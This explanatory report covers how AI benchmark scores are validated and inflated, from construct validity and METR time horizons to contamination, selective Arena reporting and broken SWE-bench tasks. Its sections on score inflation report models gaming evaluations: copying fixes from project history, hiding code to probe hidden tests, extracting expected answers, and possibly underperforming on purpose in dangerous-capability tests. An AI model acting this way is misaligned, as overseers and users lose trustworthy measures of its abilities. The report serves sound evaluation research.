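A score supports a claim about "reasoning" only if people agree on what reasoning is. Of the reviewed papers, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad idea to building a test, without first explicitly defining the idea.

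BBQ, a test of social bias, can also measure reasoning ability. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report when they release a commercial model.

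*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure for deciding which claims a score can support. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about something directly measurable (a "criterion") or a construct such as reasoning ability, then checks whether the test measured that same thing. If not, the evaluator has to show that what the test measured predicts what the claim is about, or argue that a construct connects the two.

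The evidence needed to support a claim based on a benchmark score depends on the type of claim. Every claim needs content validity, meaning that the tasks cover the subject, and external validity, meaning that the result holds in other settings. A claim about a criterion that the test did not measure also needs criterion validity, shown for example by a correlation between the test and the criterion. A claim about a construct, such as reasoning ability, needs construct validity, meaning that the test reflects the parts of the construct, agrees with other measures of it, and can be distinguished from measures of different things. Consequential validity concerns the effects of acting on the claim.

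Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced it:

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Main evidence needed | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Good coverage of the subjects, and similar results on other such tests | Experts wrote the questions, but some topics may be missing and there is no comparison with other tests |
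| The model can answer science questions in general | A link between GPQA scores and other science exams | Human experts do much better than non-experts, but there is no correlation with real graduate exams |
| The model has general reasoning ability | Agreement with other reasoning tests, and a way to separate reasoning from knowledge and memory | No such agreement shown, and reasoning not clearly separated from knowledge |

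How much evidence a claim needs also depends on what happens if it is wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues advise decision-makers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to require stronger evidence and independent replication where errors could do serious harm. The same reasoning score might justify using a model in a puzzle game but not in medical triage.

The procedure can't determine exactly how much evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of GPQA subjective. Some claims also require a tested theory of how abilities relate, such as scientific and medical reasoning, and such theories mostly don't exist for AI. The procedure is most useful for narrowing a claim to what the score can support.

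Bean and colleagues reach a similar result with a checklist for benchmark makers. It covers defining the ability being tested, isolating it from other skills, choosing representative tasks and explaining the limits of reused data. It also covers contamination, statistics, error analysis and the case for validity. They apply the checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly valid for "logical reasoning".

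### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when strong models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. For example, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores at six effort settings all lie between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, so the benchmark can barely measure the effect of extra reasoning. With the Standard harness, the scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, which leaves room to measure improvement.

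The obvious response is a harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved that August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The statements are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so there is no answer key to contain errors or leak to a developer. The original FrontierMath is more exposed to leaks because OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

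Nobody knows how hard each unsolved problem is, so a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the problems are extremely hard. A set of 68 problems is also small, and a problem stops testing discovery once someone publishes a solution.

Researchers have also tried to replace percentage scores with scales that have no maximum. Some combine many benchmarks of different difficulty, and others express performance as the length of task a model can complete.

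### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses the approach that Ho and colleagues developed for comparing models on different tests. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer adjusts all these values together until the predicted scores fit the actual ones as closely as possible.

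On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 3 should score 95%. Raising capability from 3 to 3.5 adds less than 4 points, because the benchmark is nearly saturated. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 3.5 and the same slope, the same improvement raises the score from 18% to 50%. The index can therefore keep rising as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks.

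Models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. If some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, so models tested on only one of the two can be placed on the same scale. The scale has no natural zero because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI has to choose the zero and the unit, so a model at 150 is not 50% more capable than one at 100.

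A single number summarizes a model's abilities well if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything else. There is some evidence that they are. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with each other. They also found that assuming one general ability predicted which questions each model would get right nearly as well as assuming separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge.

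The open models in the study by Desai and colleagues ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Across a range that wide, almost any two abilities will rise together, just as height and vocabulary do among children aged 3 to 15. This doesn't show that the abilities are the same, or that they would still rise together among ten leading models of similar overall strength. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability.

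Two models can therefore get the same index score even if one is excellent at mathematics but poor at using a web browser and the other is the reverse. The index can also hide uneven progress, such as the fast gains in reasoning but almost none in stored facts that Li found.

Some behaviours cannot be measured on a single scale. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. Averaging the two scores could give a model that refuses too often the same result as one that refuses too rarely.

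### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, introduced the 50% time horizon in its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, regardless of how long the model takes.

METR's current set has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to do the task and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. For the rest, it mainly relies on expert estimates of the time needed. The model attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure.

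METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula for turning these results into a horizon. It can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and β that best fit the results. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. METR gives less weight to each task in a group of similar ones, so that a group of 20 counts about as much as four or five unrelated tasks.

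A 50% horizon is an average over tasks that can differ a great deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who already knows the code could finish similar work faster.

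When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, but only to 31, and none lasts more than 30 hours. For a very capable model, the estimate therefore depends heavily on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

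METR's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a few failures on very easy tasks can change a time horizon, even one below 16 hours. The model's official 50% horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, this horizon fell to about 9 hours, even though the altered results were better. The original failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. In the altered data, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

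Removing the tasks METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times are the most likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

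METR's confidence intervals for time horizons often extend by a factor of two in each direction, mostly because of the choice of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. A twofold error therefore equals about seven months of progress at the longer-term rate.

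Horizons for software also don't carry over to other kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, so a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on those tasks. For some sets of tasks, a horizon may have no clear meaning. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and a model's chance of success.

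## How benchmark scores are inflated

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if test questions got into the training data, the developer published only its best results, or the model passed without doing the intended task. Much of this happens without any intent to deceive, but the people best placed to notice it often gain from high scores.

### Who gains from a high score

Developers use scores to win customers and funding, and their investors gain when a model rises in the rankings. The operators of the rankings have commercial interests too. Chatbot Arena, which two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, founded in 2023 and which was later renamed LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes. It raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Sacra's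 investment research report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that LMArena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million that June, and says the company sells data on users' preferences back to AI labs.

LMArena earns money from companies it ranks. It has a strong reason to protect its reputation, because nobody would pay for a ranking they didn't trust, but it also has a reason to keep large developers happy. People also bet on the ranking. A market listed by Struct on whether Google would be first at the end of August 2025 had a volume of $2 million.

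### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can easily happen by accident, since developers train on huge collections of web pages and people copy benchmark questions onto many sites. A developer could also add the questions on purpose, and the score would look the same.

Researchers have several ways to check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. One is to test how well the model predicts the text of the questions. Unusually good predictions may mean it has seen them before, but the text may also be easy to predict. Another method is to show the model half of a question and ask for the rest. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a stricter version, in which the model has to supply a missing wrong option from a multiple-choice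 question. The question and the correct answer don't determine the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that gets it right has probably memorised it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed far fewer options correctly on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They still got some of the new ones right, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a few correct guesses are only weak evidence of memorisation.

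*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has more direct evidence. It tested four public base models, the versions that developers release before most post-training, on 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and one new question, and the researchers let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the options and the reference answer, and none of it was in the prompt.

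Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the reference solutions. In one problem it even copied the misspelling "examble". The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
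|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjusted score underestimates ability, though, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to under 4%, which is surely far below what it could do on similar new problems. But the strict matching rule also misses some leaks. HumanEval+ consists of the HumanEval problems with more thorough tests, yet only 6% of it counts as leaked for ERNIE, probably because its reference solutions are worded differently.

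Models that have seen the test questions do not always score higher. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, to training data. A single copy lowered the model's loss on the test below the level that unlimited training on uncontaminated data would reach. The contaminated models' advantage shrank when they had to write long solutions or when their output was more random, because a single error could stop them from reproducing the memorised solution.

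*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, compared two matched training runs of 100 billion tokens, one with contaminated data and one without. Removing the contamination substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, such as the reading test DROP. On a set of hard coding problems, the model scored close to zero either way. The declines may overstate the effect of memorisation. For DROP, the researchers removed over 60,000 training examples, including legitimate practice questions, so the model also had less practice at such tasks.

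### Freshly written parallel tests

A new test that matches the old one in content and difficulty can show how much of a score depends on familiarity with the old questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by having people write new problems in the same style. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both sets.

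A more recent parallel test, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Some of each drop may be because the modified tasks are harder. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, so they are weak evidence that one model is more overfitted than the other.

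A model can score lower on modified versions of a benchmark's tasks even if it never saw the originals. Its developer may have trained it on many similar problems or tuned it to the benchmark's answer format. This practice, often called benchmaxxing, makes scores a poor guide to how well the model does other work, even if the test stays secret.

Stronger evidence of exposure comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives agents (models that act through software tools) computer tasks and grades them with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. This example alone isn't conclusive, because a musician could guess the conventional ranges for choral writing. But the model listed hidden requirements on 34 of 66 tasks,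 compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. While solving tasks, it did so on 9 of 63, compared with 1 for Kimi K3. The exact counts are uncertain because another model judged what counted as a hidden requirement.

### Choosing the best of many entries

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players who haven't all faced each other. A model that is d points ahead should win a share of

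1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the votes. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many private versions of a model under false names and published only the one they preferred. In the lead-up to Llama 4, Meta tested 27 on the main site and 16 more on the ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic labs tested none.

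Testing many versions raises the published score even if they are all equally good. Suppose a developer enters n copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each measured score has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 11 points. That is roughly the error implied by the confidence intervals of about ±21 that Singh and colleagues report for one model. The expected best score is then 1,200 plus 11 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws:

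| Private entries | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1,206 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1,209 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,217 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1,222 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1,225 |

In practice the versions also differ in quality. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 15.6. The best of 27 will then appear about 31 points better than the average version, but only half of that lead will reflect a real difference in quality.

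Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from their employer, Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer exploits that noise by publishing the best of several results. LMArena's better objection is that Singh and colleagues simulated the size of the gain using a spread of scores they chose themselves. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Those figures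 would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an error of only about 5 points per version.

LMArena adds that this advantage disappears as new votes come in after a model's release, because new votes carry new random errors. New votes do remove the part of the lead due to luck, but a version that suits Arena voters particularly well keeps its advantage even if it is no better at anything else.

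Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to Arena data. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the total, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from Reka, a small company. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

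LMArena replies that the experiment provides no evidence of how people would vote, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge. This objection is too strong, since Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena scores. Still, a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training a model for one benchmark raises its score on the other by the same amount.

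The two sides also give different figures for the share of data that goes to open models, because they define "open" differently. LMArena puts the share at 40.9% and disputes a figure of 8.8%. Singh and colleagues give a similar figure, 8.9%, but only for fully open-source models. Adding their figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

LMArena denies favouring large companies and says that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. It points out that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only after asking why one of Cohere's models appeared so rarely. They acknowledge that Cohere competes with the companies they criticise. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that LMArena avoided the main issue in its first reply. A company could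 test dozens of versions and publish only the best score, he argued.

### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models (quoted by Willison). The version Meta released to the public was different. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and said Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to the news site The Decoder (2025), the battles show that the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

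The votes were genuine, and the score was probably a fair measure of how much Arena visitors liked that version, but it misled readers who took it as a score for the model they could download. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Choosing a separate version for each test gives a set of scores that no single model achieved.

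### What developers choose to report

A developer can also raise a score by giving the model more attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem in 40% of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in five is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. Real attempts at the same problem tend to fail in similar ways, so the actual gain is usually smaller. The higher figure is useful if a program can pick out the correct attempt, but misleading for a user who gets one answer and can't check it.

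Limits on cost and the number of turns a model can take also affect its score. GPT-5 first scored 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark from Scale AI. It scored 36.3% on Scale AI's leaderboard with no cap on cost and up to 250 turns. OpenAI later described progress on the benchmark as a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Measured from 36.3%, the gain would be 44 points instead of 57.

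Developers also choose which tests and rivals to include. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (November 2026) still uses SWE-bench Pro and leaves the cells for some rival models blank. A cell can be blank for an innocent reason, such as a rival no longer publishing scores on that test. But a count of wins in such a table includes only the comparisons that the developer could make or wanted to make.

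### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The SWE-bench family of benchmarks has had nearly all these problems, along with faulty tests that made scores too low. In the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, each task is a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests, some of which check whether the change has broken anything else.

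Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500. It published these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the set became a standard part of model announcements. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI looked into why progress had slowed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a new function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other bugs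 that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

These percentages apply only to the 138 difficult tasks and correspond to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If no honest solution could pass any of those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only slightly above the record.

A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description.

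GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in the conversations, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated tasks. The audit is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI's researchers, working with AI agents, confirmed 200 of them (27.4% of the public set), while five engineers per task judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

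Some of these flaws lower scores, as in SWE-bench Verified, but others raise them. The engineers found that in 9.4% of all tasks, the most common problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best models must have passed many broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 of the 731 tasks, but the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

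Some models also looked up the answers. The test environment contained each software project's full history, including the later change that fixed the problem. The data company Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied the fix from this history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026).

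Cursor, which makes programming software, audited Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. gmagazine reports that the model retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had retrieved the answer on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%) but lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the answer.

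All these auditors had something to gain. OpenAI competes on the benchmark, and any developer has a reason to retire a test on which its rivals do well. Cursor sells its own model, Composer 2.5, and Datacurve made DeepSWE, a rival benchmark. OpenAI's findings are more credible because some of them reflect badly on the company, which reported contamination in its own model and withdrew its advice within five months.

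The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating through project histories or web searches. Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had dropped SWE-bench Pro for a similar reason before OpenAI's retraction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

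### Models that cheat during a test

Looking up a fix is one way a model can exploit the test instead of doing the task. METR (2026) found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not produce a reliable time horizon for the model. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

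Sol's rate of detected cheating was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. The result in June 2026 depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
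| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's long-term rate of one doubling every seven months, that gap equals more than two and a half years of progress.

Each way of scoring Sol's cheating attempts has a problem. Counting them all as failures can underestimate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

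The usual rule makes sense for a buyer, who wants the work done as instructed. For someone assessing risk, a successful exploit is evidence of technical skill and of a tendency to break rules, and a lower time horizon reflects neither. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on the general trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

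METR notes that its harness prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a high rate of cheating may partly reflect unclear instructions. Scores can also be too low, because a model may underperform on purpose, or its developer may make it underperform, in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score could lead to restrictions.

### Defences and their costs

Keeping test questions secret protects against contamination and makes it harder to train for the test. According to Scale AI, SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 tasks based on private companies' code. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for mistakes. The broken tasks OpenAI found were in the public set, and similar faults in the held-out set could go unnoticed for years. Tasks also become less secret with use, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions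 to its developer's servers.

Private tests are expensive as well. OpenAI has experts write the tasks for its GDPval benchmark and trained reviewers grade the answers, which it calls resource-intensive. Cheaper precautions for public benchmarks include password-protecting the files and adding a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. The string works only if developers filter for it and nobody copies the questions without it.

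Benchmark makers can also replace old questions. According to *TestJack* (2026), an academic audit of coding benchmarks, Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch, with hand-written tests meant to accept any correct solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a cleaned-up successor to SWE-Bench Pro that is meant to be harder to game. New versions take a lot of expert time to make, and their scores can't be directly compared with earlier ones.

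New tests may also become outdated quickly. DeepSWE's first version dates from June 2026. By November, the nine models in the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* all scored between 63% and 76% on it, and two models had already scored much lower on its modified tasks. Removing only the leaked questions takes less work than writing a new test but may leave too few questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the useful information in an old, contaminated benchmark comes from the few questions that are still difficult and have not leaked.

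Independent testers can prevent a developer from choosing its own settings and reporting only its best runs. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran the benchmark itself, first reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 to check its own set-up. Independent testing does not prevent faulty tasks or contamination, which affect every tester's results.

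Independent testers also have to pay for the computing and often depend on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

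Disclosure rules are probably the easiest defence against selection. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish the score of every version a developer submits and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. In the worked example above, testing three versions instead of 27 would reduce the expected gain from luck from 22 points to about 9. Developers would get less feedback before release, and some might stop submitting unfinished models.

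LMArena (2025) adopted weaker rules that September. If it tested a model before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, and it publishes a list of retired models. Developers may still test several private versions, see the results and withdraw the ones they don't want. Publishing just the number of versions tested would take LMArena almost no effort and would let readers estimate how much of a high score was luck.

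## From capability to risk of harm

A weaker model that millions of people rely on or anyone can download may do more harm than a highly capable one whose developer controls who can use it and for what. The number of attackers, their tools and their targets' defences also affect the risk.

Suppose hypothetically that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack and that 1% of them succeed without AI. Model A would raise an attacker's chance of success to 5%, but its safeguards keep 95% of attackers from using it. Model B would raise the chance to only 2%, but anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Model B adds 10 successful attacks a year (1,000 × 0.01) and model A adds 2 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04), although a capability test would rank A as more dangerous.

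### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold applies to the number of operations used in training, a capability threshold to what the model can do, and a risk threshold to the probability and severity of harm.

| Threshold | Example | Function | Main weakness |
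|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act | First filter, to pick out models for closer checks and basic precautions such as security | Only loosely related to harm |
| Capability | The model can give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Main trigger for further safety measures, including a pause | Leaves out who has access and how well society is prepared |
| Risk | The chance that criminals use the model to cause a given amount of damage may rise by only so many percentage points | Ideal basis for decisions, but for now mainly a guide for setting capability thresholds | Estimates are very unreliable |

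Other industries use risk thresholds directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Engineers can estimate such small probabilities partly because they have long records of past failures, which AI researchers lack.

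Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and works out how capable the model would have to be for the risk to exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it. In 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or defences may hold.

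Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. A company that measures both cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths is less likely to accidentally tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to declare a risk acceptable after seeing the estimate, but also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

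Judging risk indirectly, through capability thresholds, still involves uncertainty. If a company misjudges how a capability leads to harm, it will set the threshold in the wrong place. But outside experts can examine the company's reasoning before the release of a particular model depends on it.

Using compute only as a filter has wider support. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that favours compute thresholds, also treats them as a trigger for further scrutiny and accepts that compute does not track every risk.

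### A lower line for biology

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, adjusted its compute threshold for a particular danger. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) notes that the threshold was only 10^23 for models that use biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. The higher threshold would have missed most specialised biology models.

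The lower threshold would have affected a very different group of developers. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, about the speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1, 10^23 operations take about 69,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Reaching 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

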